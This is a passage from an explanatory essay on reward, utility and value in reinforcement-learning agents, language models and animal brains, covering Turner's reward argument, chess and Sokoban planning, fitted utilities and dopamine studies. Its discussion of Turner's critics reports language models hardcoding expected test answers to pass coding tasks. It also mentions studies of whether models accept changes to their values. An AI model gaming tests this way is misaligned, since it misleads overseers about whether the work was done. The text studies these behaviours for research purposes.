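where τ, the temperature, sets how much the agent cares about variety, and Q and V include a bonus for it. If τ is 1 and a robot in the kitchen goes left 90% of the time and right 10%, then going left must be worth log 0.9 − log 0.1 ≈ 2.2 more than going right. But the two actions could be worth 10 and 7.8, or −5 and −7.2, and the policy would be the same. The robot's behaviour in the kitchen can't tell an observer whether the kitchen is a good place to be. That shows only in some other place, such as a hallway where one door leads to the kitchen and another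 to the basement. Real actors satisfy the equation only roughly, if at all, so even the gap of 2.2 is uncertain.

### Whether the trained agent pursues reward

Textbooks often describe a reinforcement learner as an agent that tries to maximise reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argued that this confuses what the training does with what the trained agent pursues. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably choose to get reward without doing the task rather than do the task and get no reward. For example, a cleaning robot would be a reward optimizer if it reliably chose to have its reward button pressed and leave the floor dirty, rather than clean the floor without a press.

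Suppose a person trains such a robot by pressing the button whenever it puts trash in the bin. Each press strengthens whatever the robot was doing at the time, such as spotting trash, gripping it and carrying it to the bin. Later the robot learns that the button causes these changes. Turner sees no reason for the robot to start pressing the button itself, because no press has ever strengthened a tendency to seek presses. A robot that can look ahead may even avoid the button, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of picking up trash. He thinks people avoid some drugs for similar reasons.

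Turner argues that his view is compatible with proofs that reinforcement learning finds the policy with the most reward, because the proofs don't apply to agents in the real world, which can't try every action in every state. An agent that did so would soon kill itself. The proofs cover methods such as value iteration, which keeps a table of estimated values and spreads each state's value back to the states that lead to it. If taking a drug on the other side of the world brings an enormous reward, an agent following the table will eventually go there.

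Turner also considers the argument that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that aim at reward. Evolution selected for fitness, but people don't aim at fitness. This shows that the inference isn't valid in general, but it doesn't show that reward-seeking is unlikely. Turner's better point is that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always comes with it. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training can't favour agents that want reward over agents that want the goal or agents that head for red things.

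Experiments have produced agents of this last kind. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. They also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent often still went to that corner. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization: the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend.

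"Get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" both fit every training game, so anyone inferring the agent's utility function from those games would have had to guess between them. When the coin was moved, the agent's behaviour fit only "get to the right-hand end". This doesn't show that the network contains a goal of reaching the end, because a simple tendency to run right and jump over things would produce the same behaviour, and so might other correlates that nobody thought to test. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent became much more likely to go for the coin when they placed it randomly in a small share of the training levels. This fits Turner's account, because reward no longer always came with reaching the end.

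Several replies limit the scope of Turner's argument. Reward is the goal by construction for agents that plan by searching for actions with high predicted reward. Turner accepts this for AIXI, and a later note restricts his essay to policy-gradient methods that learn without a model of the environment, although he thinks the essay's main lessons hold more widely. AlphaZero complicates his further claim that reward isn't a kind of utility function. The score for a finished game trains AlphaZero's network, as a reward does, but the search also uses that score to compare moves, as it would use a utility function.

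The robot in Turner's story starts out with no idea of reward, so it already has other habits by the time it learns about the button. But a language model has been trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before any reinforcement learning begins, so this later training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. In 2022 Turner said he had not yet analysed this case, and he has since dropped his claim that thoughts about reward would come too late for training to reinforce them.

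Critics also point out that language models cheat on their tasks. For example, a model asked to write a program may instead write in the answers that the tests check for. This earns a high score, but we would expect it both from a model that wants reward and from one that has learned to make tests pass. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to offer the model a choice between reward with failing tests and passing tests without reward, and see which it reliably chose.

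The argument is also harder to apply to an agent that never stops learning. *Two Notions of a Goal* (2025), a LessWrong post, notes that if training has a cut-off, the agent only acts after that point and reward no longer changes it. People learn and act at the same time. Someone who takes up a hobby acts on her present values while the hobby's pleasures and annoyances change them.

### Plans inside game networks

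A policy without a separate planner or critic might be a large collection of habits or might compute something like a plan internally. Researchers have looked for plans in Leela Chess Zero (Leela), a chess engine based on AlphaZero's design. Its network has 15 layers and handles each of the 64 squares separately, so one can look up what it has computed about a given square at a given layer. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off the engine's search and studied only the network's choice of move.

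They started with 900,000 chess puzzles that have a single winning move. They dropped those that a weaker version of Leela could solve, since rules of thumb might be enough for them, and those that Leela itself got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If Leela only recognised good-looking knight moves, its computations about h4 should matter little to its choice of g6.

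To test this, Jenner and colleagues ran the network on the puzzle and on a version altered by adding or removing a piece so that the move was no longer good. They then copied the numbers for one square at one layer from the altered run into the original run. This method, called activation patching, measures how much the network relies on those numbers. At layer 10, patching the square of the third move (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive of the unrelated squares reduced them by only 0.55.

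They also found a component in layer 12 that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting one number in that component to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Finally, they trained a probe, a small separate model, to predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal numbers. It was 92% accurate.

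These results concern puzzles chosen because they seemed to need look-ahead, and the paper doesn't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that look-ahead depends heavily on the position. In some positions the network processes information about moves up to seven turns ahead, and it processes more than one line of play.

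A network can plan the right move and still play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the same network would have made if it had stopped at each layer. In many puzzles, a middle layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" and found that the look-ahead worked normally in them. Nearly half ended in checkmate, and 87.3% involved a sacrifice. In about two thirds, the network played a quiet move instead of the winning one.

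Leela's network, like AlphaZero's, outputs both a choice of move and a forecast of the result, and Sandmann and colleagues compared the two. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the forecast was better after the correct move than after the move the network chose. This is direct evidence that a learned agent can contain a good estimate of value and still choose an option that the estimate ranks lower. The puzzles were selected because the network chose the wrong move, so the result doesn't show how often the two outputs disagree in ordinary play.

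The researchers suspected that the last layers had learned to prefer safe play, which is sensible in most games. When they pushed the network's internal numbers away from safety, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Search may also correct some of these mistakes, because simulated games use the forecast as well as the move probabilities. An observer who watched only the network's moves might conclude that it valued a safe king more than a win, although training never rewarded safety itself.

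Leela learned from the recommendations of a search, so perhaps it's not so surprising that it picked up some look-ahead. Agents that learn only from reward can acquire it too. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and a box pushed into a corner can be stuck for good. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues (2025) studied a Sokoban agent called DRC, which was trained without a model of the game or a planning procedure. Using probes, they could read from the network what the agent was going to do and how this would affect the boxes. When they altered these internal plans, the agent's behaviour changed accordingly.

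The plans appeared at the same stage of training as another sign of planning: the agent began to do better when it had extra time to compute before moving. Its method resembled a search that works forward from the present position and backward from the goal at once. Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues later traced some of the mechanism in a network of this type. They found that the network represents candidate paths as activity favouring particular directions on particular squares, and that when paths conflict, the one with stronger activity prevails. They compared the strengths of this activity to a value function. However, these strengths rank ways of pushing a box within one puzzle, which is much narrower than ranking every outcome the agent might bring about.

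### Utilities fitted to language models' answers

A language model learns to predict the next piece of text, and further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions. Nobody writes a utility function for it, but one can still check whether its choices between outcomes fit a utility function. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Utility Engineering*. They described outcomes in words and had the model pick one from each pair. Because a model may answer differently each time, they repeated each question, with the two outcomes in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

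They then fitted a model of choice that goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. Each outcome has an average utility μ, with a spread σ for the noise, and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ turns a number into a probability, with 0 giving 50%. Suppose all the spreads are 1, and a model picks saving a forest over getting a new laptop 76% of the time, and the laptop over a free lunch 76% of the time. The forest is then about 1 unit above the laptop and the laptop about 1 unit above the lunch. That puts the forest 2 units above the lunch, so the model should choose it over the lunch about 92% of the time. If it chose the lunch more often than the forest, the three preferences would form a cycle and no set of averages would fit. The method can therefore fail, unlike the function from the first section that gives a 1 to whatever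 an agent does.

Mazeika and colleagues reported that larger models had fewer preference cycles and fit the equation better. In larger models, the fitted utility of a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its prizes, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. They used the fitted utilities to calculate exchange rates between goods, and to compare models on political questions and on whether the models accept changes to their values. They concluded that language models have coherent value systems that do more than repeat biases in their training data.

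Coherent answers to questions of the same form are good evidence for an as-if utility over the outcomes on the list. It is less clear how well that utility predicts answers to questions of other forms. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell tested the cultural preferences of leading language models and found that these preferences changed a great deal depending on how the questions were presented. They also found that a model's preferences on some cultural dimensions poorly predicted its preferences on others.

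Forced choice can also create the appearance of a preference or hide the lack of one. A model that always picks whichever outcome comes first will choose each outcome half the time once the order is swapped, which the equation treats as indifference. A model that would otherwise call two outcomes equally good must still name one, so a slight bias toward one phrasing becomes a difference in utility. Asking each question in many versions reduces the effect of phrasing. Offering "neither" as an answer would show which differences disappear when the model doesn't have to choose.

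A language model that says it prefers saving a forest to getting a laptop may not act on this preference in other tasks, such as booking flights or repairing code. Mazeika and colleagues looked beyond the models' answers by training probes that could read the fitted utilities from the models' internal numbers. The probes show that the information is there, but not that the models use it to choose. A network can compute a good score and still choose something else, as in Leela's forgotten puzzles.

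### Units that predict success

Removing a piece of information from a network and seeing what changes can show whether the network uses it. Xu and colleagues tried this with language models that solve mathematics problems. They trained a probe to predict, from the numbers a model computes at one of its layers (which they call neurons), whether the model would get the answer right. A correct answer counted as a reward of 1 and a wrong one as 0, so the probe's output estimates value in the reinforcement-learning sense.

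They then gradually removed the inputs that contributed least to the probe's predictions. The predictions barely got worse even with less than 1% of the inputs left, or a few dozen in a model with several thousand per layer. They called the remaining inputs value neurons. They also found another small set whose activity tracks sudden changes in the chance of success during an answer, and called these dopamine neurons after brain cells that are thought to do something similar.

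It isn't surprising that so few units are enough, since a probability of success is a single number that one unit could in principle hold. The more interesting result came from setting the top 1% of value neurons to zero in one layer at a time. The model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5, normally solved 75.2% of the problems in MATH500, a standard set of mathematics questions.

| What they set to zero (1% of units in one layer) | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Average |
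|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | 37.0% | 13.6% | 29.4% | 1.2% | 20.3% |
| Random units | 77.0% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 74.6% |
| Units that help a probe predict the next word | 76.4% | 76.8% | 77.4% | 75.2% | 76.4% |
| Units that Wanda, a pruning method, rates as important | 74.8% | 48.2% | 67.0% | 73.4% | 65.8% |

The damage varied by task. Setting the value neurons in layer 2 to zero lowered the model's score from 93.0% to 52.8% on GSM8K, a set of simpler mathematics problems. Its score on one test of factual recall rose from 42.6% to 46.2%, and its score on another fell from 27.2% to 24.2%. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons are related to reward and aren't just important for every task.

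They describe these experiments as preliminary and name two possible problems. A probe trained on a different set of answers might pick out different units. The value neurons may also overlap with units that generally have very large activity, in which case setting them to zero could disrupt the model's computations even if they carry no information about success. The results on factual recall are evidence against complete disruption. But a factual answer can be a few words long, while a mathematical solution has many steps, and a slight disturbance at each could ruin it.

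The predictions are modestly accurate. Xu and colleagues measured them by the chance that the probe rates a question the model goes on to answer correctly above one it gets wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. Before the model had written anything, the value neurons scored 0.67 on average across four models and two sets of questions. Question length alone scored 0.62, and for the smallest model it did better than the value neurons on both sets. The probe may therefore be partly detecting simple signs that a question is hard. By the end of an answer, its score was mostly above 0.8.

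Even perfect predictions of success wouldn't amount to a utility function. A student may know that she has a 90% chance of passing history and a 20% chance of passing physics, but these forecasts don't show which exam she would rather pass, or whether she wants to pass either. Likewise, the value neurons help predict whether an answer will be correct, but the researchers decided that a correct answer counts as 1. To show that the neurons work as a utility function, one would have to offer the model a choice between outcomes, change the neurons' activity for one outcome, and find that the model's preference changed to match.

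Xu and colleagues built a system in which a score of this kind determines how the text continues. At the end of each paragraph, the model wrote four possible continuations, the probe for the dopamine neurons scored them, and a search program kept the one with the highest score. Averaged over three models, accuracy on MATH500 was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when the program kept one at random. If an engineer put a minus sign in front of the score, the search would keep the continuation that the probe rated worst. However, the scoring and the choice both take place outside the language model, which does not compare four continuations in this way when it writes an answer on its own.

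## Where the brain's rewards come from

When a learning program plays Ms. Pac-Man, the game rewards it for each pellet it eats by sending it the increase in score, as a number, through a channel that carries nothing else. An animal that bites into an apple gets taste, texture and smell through its ordinary senses, and its brain has to work out from these that eating the apple was good. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?* (2019), call this the reward paradox. Reinforcement learning explains how rewards change behaviour, but it takes the rewards as given.

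One answer is that evolution supplied the brain's reward function, much as a programmer supplies the scoring rules of a game. Juechems and Summerfield agree that animals have inborn mechanisms for needs such as hunger. But an inborn table that lists sugar as +5 and pain as −5 would not be enough, because the value of a hamburger depends on whether the eater is hungry, nervous about an exam or a vegetarian. Eating also changes what an animal needs next, whereas points in a video game usually have no further effect. This difference is often hard to see in laboratory experiments, because researchers normally end a session when a monkey working for sips of liquid is no longer thirsty.

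### Reward as a return to balance

In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that animals act to correct imbalances in the body. A lack of water creates a drive, thirst, and behaviour that reduces the drive is reinforced. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) turned this idea into a reward function that a learning agent can use.

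They describe the state of the body, H, as a list of numbers h₁, h₂ and so on, for quantities such as water, glucose and temperature. Each has a set point, h₁*, h₂* and so on, which is its ideal level. The drive D is the distance of the body from its set points:

D(H) = ( |h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + … )^(1/m)

If an outcome changes the body by K, its reward is the reduction in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

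The constants n and m control how steeply the drive grows. Keramati and Gutkin need n to be larger than m, and m larger than 1, to match what animals do. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive of an animal that lacks only water is the square of its shortage. A drink that supplies 2 units of water then has these rewards:

| Water shortage before the drink | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
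| 10 | 100 | 64 | 36 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The last animal has all the water it needs, so the drink pushes it past its set point and counts as a punishment.

A drink's value also depends on the animal's other needs. If the first animal is also 10 units short of food, the same drink lowers its drive only from about 141 to 119, and is worth about 23 instead of 36. This fits evidence that strong needs suppress unrelated ones, as when hunger reduces sexual behaviour. The formula also makes the animal risk-averse. If it is 10 units short of water alone, a drink of 4 units is worth 64, which is less than twice the 36 that a drink of 2 units is worth. It will therefore prefer a certain 2 units to an even chance of 4 units or nothing.

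Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent which maximises this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to its set points, provided it discounts the future. In discrete time steps, the discounted sum of rewards works out as

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … = D(H₀) − (1 − γ) [ D(H₁) + γD(H₂) + γ²D(H₃) + … ]

The agent can't change its starting drive, D(H₀), so it can raise the total only by lowering its later drives. Without discounting, the rewards over any period add up to the first drive minus the last. An animal that nearly died of thirst before drinking would receive as much reward as one that drank at once. Keramati and Gutkin offer this as a reason why animals discount. But the argument depends on their definition of reward, because an animal that instead received a penalty equal to its drive at every step would have a reason to drink early even without discounting.

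An agent of this kind can learn to act before its body is out of balance. In one experiment, animals received a distinctive cue each day and, shortly afterwards, an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal, because they had learned to warm up in advance. A simulated agent with the homeostatic reward learned the same response.

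A drink is rewarding straight away, although the body takes time to absorb the water. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses the drink's taste and feel in the mouth to estimate its effect on the body, and calculates the reward from that estimate. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals could peck a key for water. Animals that received the water by mouth pecked eagerly until they had had enough. Animals that received the same amount through a tube into the stomach never came to peck the key readily, although water delivered that way does satisfy thirst. The estimate can be wrong. On this account, animals like saccharin because its sweetness makes the brain expect calories that saccharin doesn't provide.

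Hull's theory lost favour partly because animals will work for things that meet no need, including electrical stimulation of the brain. Animals may work for saccharin because they wrongly estimate that it meets a need, but if researchers can assume such a mistake whenever an animal wants something useless, the theory predicts very little. Juechems and Summerfield accept that people do some things simply because they like them, such as eating more dessert when they are full.

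### The salt-appetite experiment

An animal might have to taste a drink to discover that it has become more valuable. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested whether a cue that predicts a taste can change in value before the animal tastes the drink again.

Researchers trained twelve rats in a chamber with three metal levers that slid out of the walls, each with its own sound. After the first lever appeared, a tube delivered water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. Sugar water followed the second lever, and nothing followed the third. The rats didn't have to press anything. They soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

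After at least 50 pairings of lever and taste, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium. The rats had never been short of salt. The next day the researchers presented the levers without delivering any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it and, within seconds, grasped, sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change.

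Suppose training had left a rat with a stored value of −5 for the salt lever. The usual learning rule changes a stored value only after a prediction error, and nothing had yet happened to cause one since the rat became short of salt. A rat that relied on this value would therefore have stayed away from the lever. Adding "short of salt" to its description of the situation would not have helped, because it had no experience of that situation and its most similar experiences were all bad.

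The rats must have remembered that the lever led to a salty taste and worked out what that taste was worth in their new condition. In the homeostatic formula, with the same constants as before, 2 units of salt are worth −4 to a rat at its set point and 36 − 16 = 20 to a rat that is 6 units short. An agent can use this change in value only if it predicts the salt itself. A version of Keramati and Gutkin's agent that stored a single learned value for the lever would have kept avoiding it. *Reward Bases*, a later modelling paper, makes the same objection to standard value learning. Its model keeps a separate forecast for each kind of reward and weights them by the animal's present needs, so the total changes as soon as the weights do.

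Robinson and Berridge use a simpler formula, which adds log κ to the learned value, where κ is 1 in the bodily state the rat trained in and larger when the rat lacks salt. If the learned value is −2 and κ is 150, the result is about 3. This describes the switch from a negative value to a positive one, but κ can't be a general boost to motivation, since neither of the other levers became more attractive. Something in the brain has to apply κ only to the lever that signals salt.

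The switch resembles putting a minus sign in front of a chess program's utility function, because the behaviour changed without retraining. But Robinson and Berridge point out that the rats had already learned to like one lever, which may have made it easier to like another. When they tested the rats again five days later, with sodium back to normal, the attraction had largely gone. The rats had not tasted the very salty water since the day of the switch, but they had been free to drink a weaker salt solution in their cages and could have learned something from that.

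It is less clear which brain regions are responsible. In a separate group of rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons. Fos rose most in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the front of the brain, when the rats were short of salt and the salt lever was present. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in that region had no effect on salt appetite, even though dopamine neurons' response to salt varied with the animal's sodium balance.

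### Why a good reward can differ from fitness

The rats had never lacked salt, so they could not have learned that salt is good for an animal that lacks it. Presumably they inherited this rule, which evolved because a lack of salt can kill. Natural selection favours fitness, but an animal can't use its fitness as a training signal, because most of the evidence about how many descendants it will have arrives too late to guide its behaviour. Its brain instead rewards proxies, such as sweetness and warmth, that were correlated with reproductive success among its ancestors.

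One might think that proxies are only a makeshift, and that an animal would do better if each success that counts towards fitness were its reward. In 2010 Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with simulated agents. They defined the best reward function for an agent A as

r* = arg max_r E[ F(h) ]

where h is the agent's whole life history when it learns from reward r, F(h) is the fitness of that history, and the average E covers all the environments in which the agent might be born.

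Their agent lived on a grid of 36 squares with a box in two of the four corners. A closed box contained food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it in the step after opening the box. An open box closed again with a probability of 0.1 per step. Fitness was the number of times the agent ate. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, each of which gave a number to every combination of hunger and open or closed boxes. In one version of the experiment, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes held no food until halfway through. The best rewards they found for that version were:

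| Reward function | Just ate, both boxes open | Just ate, one box open | Hungry, one box half-open | Hungry, any other case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best overall | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Best that depends only on eating | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

A box stays half-open for one step after the agent opens it, so the best overall reward function makes opening boxes less unpleasant for a hungry agent than doing anything else. The agent spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes, so it already knew where to go when food appeared. It also learned to run back and forth between the boxes, while an agent with the other reward function mostly waited beside one box for it to close. With some reward functions, agents opened boxes even more often but didn't stop to eat.

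The best overall reward had to do at least as well as the best reward that depends only on eating, because the search included both. It did better because the agent had limited time to learn. Given unlimited time, the agent would have discovered how useful the boxes were without extra help from the reward. The inborn reward reflected a fact that held in every environment, that food comes from opening boxes, so the agent had to learn only where the boxes were.

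The researchers chose which features the reward could depend on, so the simulation can't show that evolution finds rewards like this, but animals do seem to have them. Singh and colleagues cite hungry rats that explored new places instead of eating, and monkeys that pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Children explore very soon after birth, too early to have learned that exploring leads to food. Someone who knew only that natural selection favours eating would guess the wrong reward function for these animals and children, as they would for the agent on the grid.

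### Byrnes's steering and learning systems

Genes can build a circuit that responds to salt on the tongue, but not one that responds to something an animal has to learn about, such as a particular lever in a laboratory. Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has proposed how inborn rules could apply to learned things. He divides the brain into a learning system and a steering system. The learning system, which he estimates makes up more than 90% of the brain, includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, and contains no knowledge of the world at birth. The steering system is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and contains inborn circuits for drives and reflexes.

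The steering system has no concept of a lever. It gets its information about the future from circuits in the learning system that learn to produce a signal just before it would otherwise arrive. *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 6. Big picture of motivation*, part of a series of forum posts by Byrnes, calls these circuits short-term predictors. When salt reaches a rat's tongue, the steering system triggers bodily reactions such as salivation. After enough pairings of the lever with salt, the predictors produce the signals for these reactions as soon as the lever appears. The steering system then combines this forecast of salt with the state of the body. The same forecast leads to "bad" if the rat has enough sodium and "good" if it lacks sodium.

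Robinson and Berridge's observations fit this account. During training, the rats gaped at the salt lever, as they do at disgusting tastes. When deprived of salt, over 80% of them licked their paws or stuck out their tongues, as they do for pleasant tastes, although no liquid had come. They did this near the end of the lever's appearance, shortly before the salt would have arrived.

An experiment by the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, which Byrnes discusses in *Incentive learning vs Dead Sea salt experiment*, seems to contradict the salt result. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The researchers then made them thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices. Only rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty pressed the lever more than they pulled the chain. The others behaved like the actor in actor-critic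 learning, which keeps acting as before if an engineer changes the reward after training.

Byrnes suggests that the difference is mostly timing. The salt lever stayed out for 8 seconds and the salt came as it withdrew, but a rat that pressed for sugar water still had to walk to a dispenser and open a flap. He proposes that forecasts of bodily reactions fade within a few seconds or a few steps, while a general sense that a plan is good lasts much longer. In one of Balleine's experiments, rats trained while hungry but now full kept pressing the lever for food but did not go on to open the flap. The smell of food at the flap may explain this, though a later study also found that prior experience in the new bodily state mattered more for distant outcomes than for immediate ones.

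Dickinson gives an example from his own life. On holiday in Sicily he ate watermelon, drank too much wine and was sick. The next day he set out to find more watermelon, and felt ill only when he was close enough to see it.

Robinson and Berridge explain the conflict differently. They think bodily states can directly change how attractive a cue is, but not the remembered value of an action. Byrnes doubts that this distinction matters much to the rat. An experiment could compare the two explanations by leaving a gap between the salt lever and the salt. Byrnes's account predicts that the switch would weaken as the gap grew, while the distinction between cues and actions gives no reason to expect this. For now, Byrnes mostly infers from a rat's behaviour whether a forecast reached the steering system, so the salt and sugar-water results can't test his theory independently.

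Anatomy gives the proposal some indirect support. The cortex and cerebellum consist largely of repeated modules, which would suit a general-purpose learner. The hypothalamus and brainstem have many specialised cell types, as a collection of separate inborn rules might require. This evidence doesn't rule out inborn knowledge in the cortex.

### Goals without a sensor

Salt is an easy case because the tongue can detect it, and each taste of salt gives the predictors the correct answer to learn from. No sense organ detects the respect of one's colleagues or a place at law school. Different people's brains also learn to represent such things differently, so genes can't specify in advance which pattern of activity an inborn circuit should respond to. The designers of Millidge's paperclip maker would face the same difficulty. Byrnes believes that even compassion grows out of inborn drives, but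 nobody has traced the steps from such a drive to an abstract goal in the way he can sketch them for salt.

Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people learn new set points for such goals. A student who decides to become a lawyer would then find passing an exam rewarding because it brings her closer to being one. They cite New York taxi drivers who tended to go home once they had earned a certain amount, even on days when fares were plentiful.

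They also describe an experiment in which people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. Participants often chose whichever animal they had fewer of, and activity in part of the prefrontal cortex tracked how much each choice reduced the imbalance. But payment depended on the smaller of the two numbers, so anyone trying to earn money would also have kept the numbers balanced. The brain activity is better evidence than their choices, because it did not depend on the total number of animals.

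Even if people have learned set points, something has to set them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent pursues a goal because of the reward it expects. If the reward is itself progress towards the goal, that explanation is circular. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that some goals are steps towards simpler needs, that others come from friends or advertising, and that the choice may be partly arbitrary. They admit they don't know how people arrive at their goals. Their theory can explain why a student who wants to be a lawyer is pleased to pass her exam, but not why she wanted to be a lawyer instead of a doctor.

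## Dopamine and learning from reward

Neuroscientists know much more about how animals learn from rewards than about why those things are rewarding. This learning depends heavily on dopamine, a chemical that certain midbrain neurons release, much of it into the striatum, a large structure beneath the cortex. When a thirsty monkey unexpectedly gets a squirt of juice, these neurons fire in a short burst. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) proposed that this burst is a prediction error, the quantity a reinforcement learner uses to correct its estimates of value. Researchers had once thought that the burst reflected pleasure.

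### A cue followed by juice

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times and juice with a reward of 10 arrives two steps later. The discount factor is 0.9, and the animal moves each estimate by a tenth of the error. At first all its estimates are 0, so the light causes no error, while the juice causes an error of 10. This raises the estimate for the moment just before the juice from 0 to 1.

On the second trial, the error at the juice is 10 − 1 = 9. An error of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 now also occurs one step earlier, when the animal passes from a moment it values at 0 to one it values at 1. This error raises the value of the light to 0.09. On the third trial, the light itself causes a small error, 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081. Because the animal updates each estimate using the one that follows it, the error moves back from the juice to the light over many trials.

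The estimates eventually settle at 10 just before the juice and 9 when the light comes on. The estimate for the moment before the light stays close to 0, because nothing tells the animal that the light is about to appear. The errors then match what Schultz and colleagues described in monkeys:

| | Error at the light | Firing at the light | Error when juice is due | Firing when juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
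| Before learning | 0 | No change | 10 | Burst |
| After learning | 0.9 × 9 − 0 = 8.1 | Burst | 10 − 10 = 0 | No change |
| After learning, no juice | 8.1 | Burst | 0 − 10 = −10 | Drop below the usual rate |

If the burst reflected pleasure, it should still come with the juice after learning, since the monkey presumably still enjoys drinking it. The drop in firing is even harder to explain without a prediction. It comes at a moment when nothing happens, so something in the brain must have kept track of when the juice was due.

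The formula also predicts a weaker burst at the light if the juice comes later. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, a review, describes monkeys whose dopamine response to a cue shrank as the delay grew from 2 to 16 seconds, although the amount of juice stayed the same. Their choices changed in a similar way, with rewards after 4, 8 and 16 seconds losing about 25%, 50% and 75% of their value compared with a reward after 2 seconds. A single discount factor can't produce these figures. If 2 extra seconds removed 25% of the value, 6 extra seconds would remove 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, and 14 extra seconds would remove 1 − 0.75⁷, or 87%. The monkeys' discounting was closer to hyperbolic, meaning that value falls steeply at first and then more slowly.

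### Millilitres or utility

The juice in this example has a reward of 10, in unspecified units. If dopamine neurons measured juice by volume, an extra drop would always cause the same prediction error. In *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* (2014), Stauffer, Lak and Schultz tested whether the neurons respond to utility instead.

They first measured the utility of juice for two monkeys, using much the same method as for the traveller choosing between holidays. They set the utility of 0.1 ml at 0 and that of 1.2 ml at 1, and found the certain amount that a monkey liked as much as a gamble with an even chance of either. On one day this was 0.76 ml, which therefore had a utility of 0.5. They repeated the method with a gamble between 0.1 and 0.76 ml to find the amount with a utility of 0.25, and used further gambles to fill in the rest of the curve.

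The curve was steepest in the middle for both monkeys. They preferred gambles when the amounts were small and avoided them when the amounts were large. The curve was also better than the average volume alone at predicting how much juice the monkeys would accept in place of 12 gambles that the researchers hadn't used to draw it.

Stauffer and colleagues then recorded 83 dopamine neurons while the monkeys received gambles without having to choose. Each gamble gave an even chance of two amounts: 0.1 or 0.4 ml, 0.5 or 0.8 ml, and 0.9 or 1.2 ml. The larger amount was always 0.15 ml above the average, so the error in millilitres was the same. But the neurons responded about twice as strongly to 0.8 ml (effect size 1.4) as to 0.4 ml (0.7) or 1.2 ml (0.6). An extra 0.15 ml adds the most utility where the curve is steepest, and economists call this added utility marginal utility.

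In another test, the monkeys received juice at random moments with no cue. Since they expected almost nothing at any given moment, the prediction error should be close to the full utility of the juice. The responses of 37 more neurons rose with the amount of juice, along nearly the same curve that the researchers had drawn from the monkeys' choices.

The units of the error affect what an animal learns about risk. An even chance of 0.1 or 1.2 ml and an even chance of 0.5 or 0.8 ml both average 0.65 ml, so a learner that averages millilitres will value them equally. When Stauffer and colleagues trained a simulated learner on the responses they had recorded, it gave a higher value to the riskier gamble, which the monkeys also preferred. The learner did not have to calculate risk separately, because averaging utilities gives expected utility.

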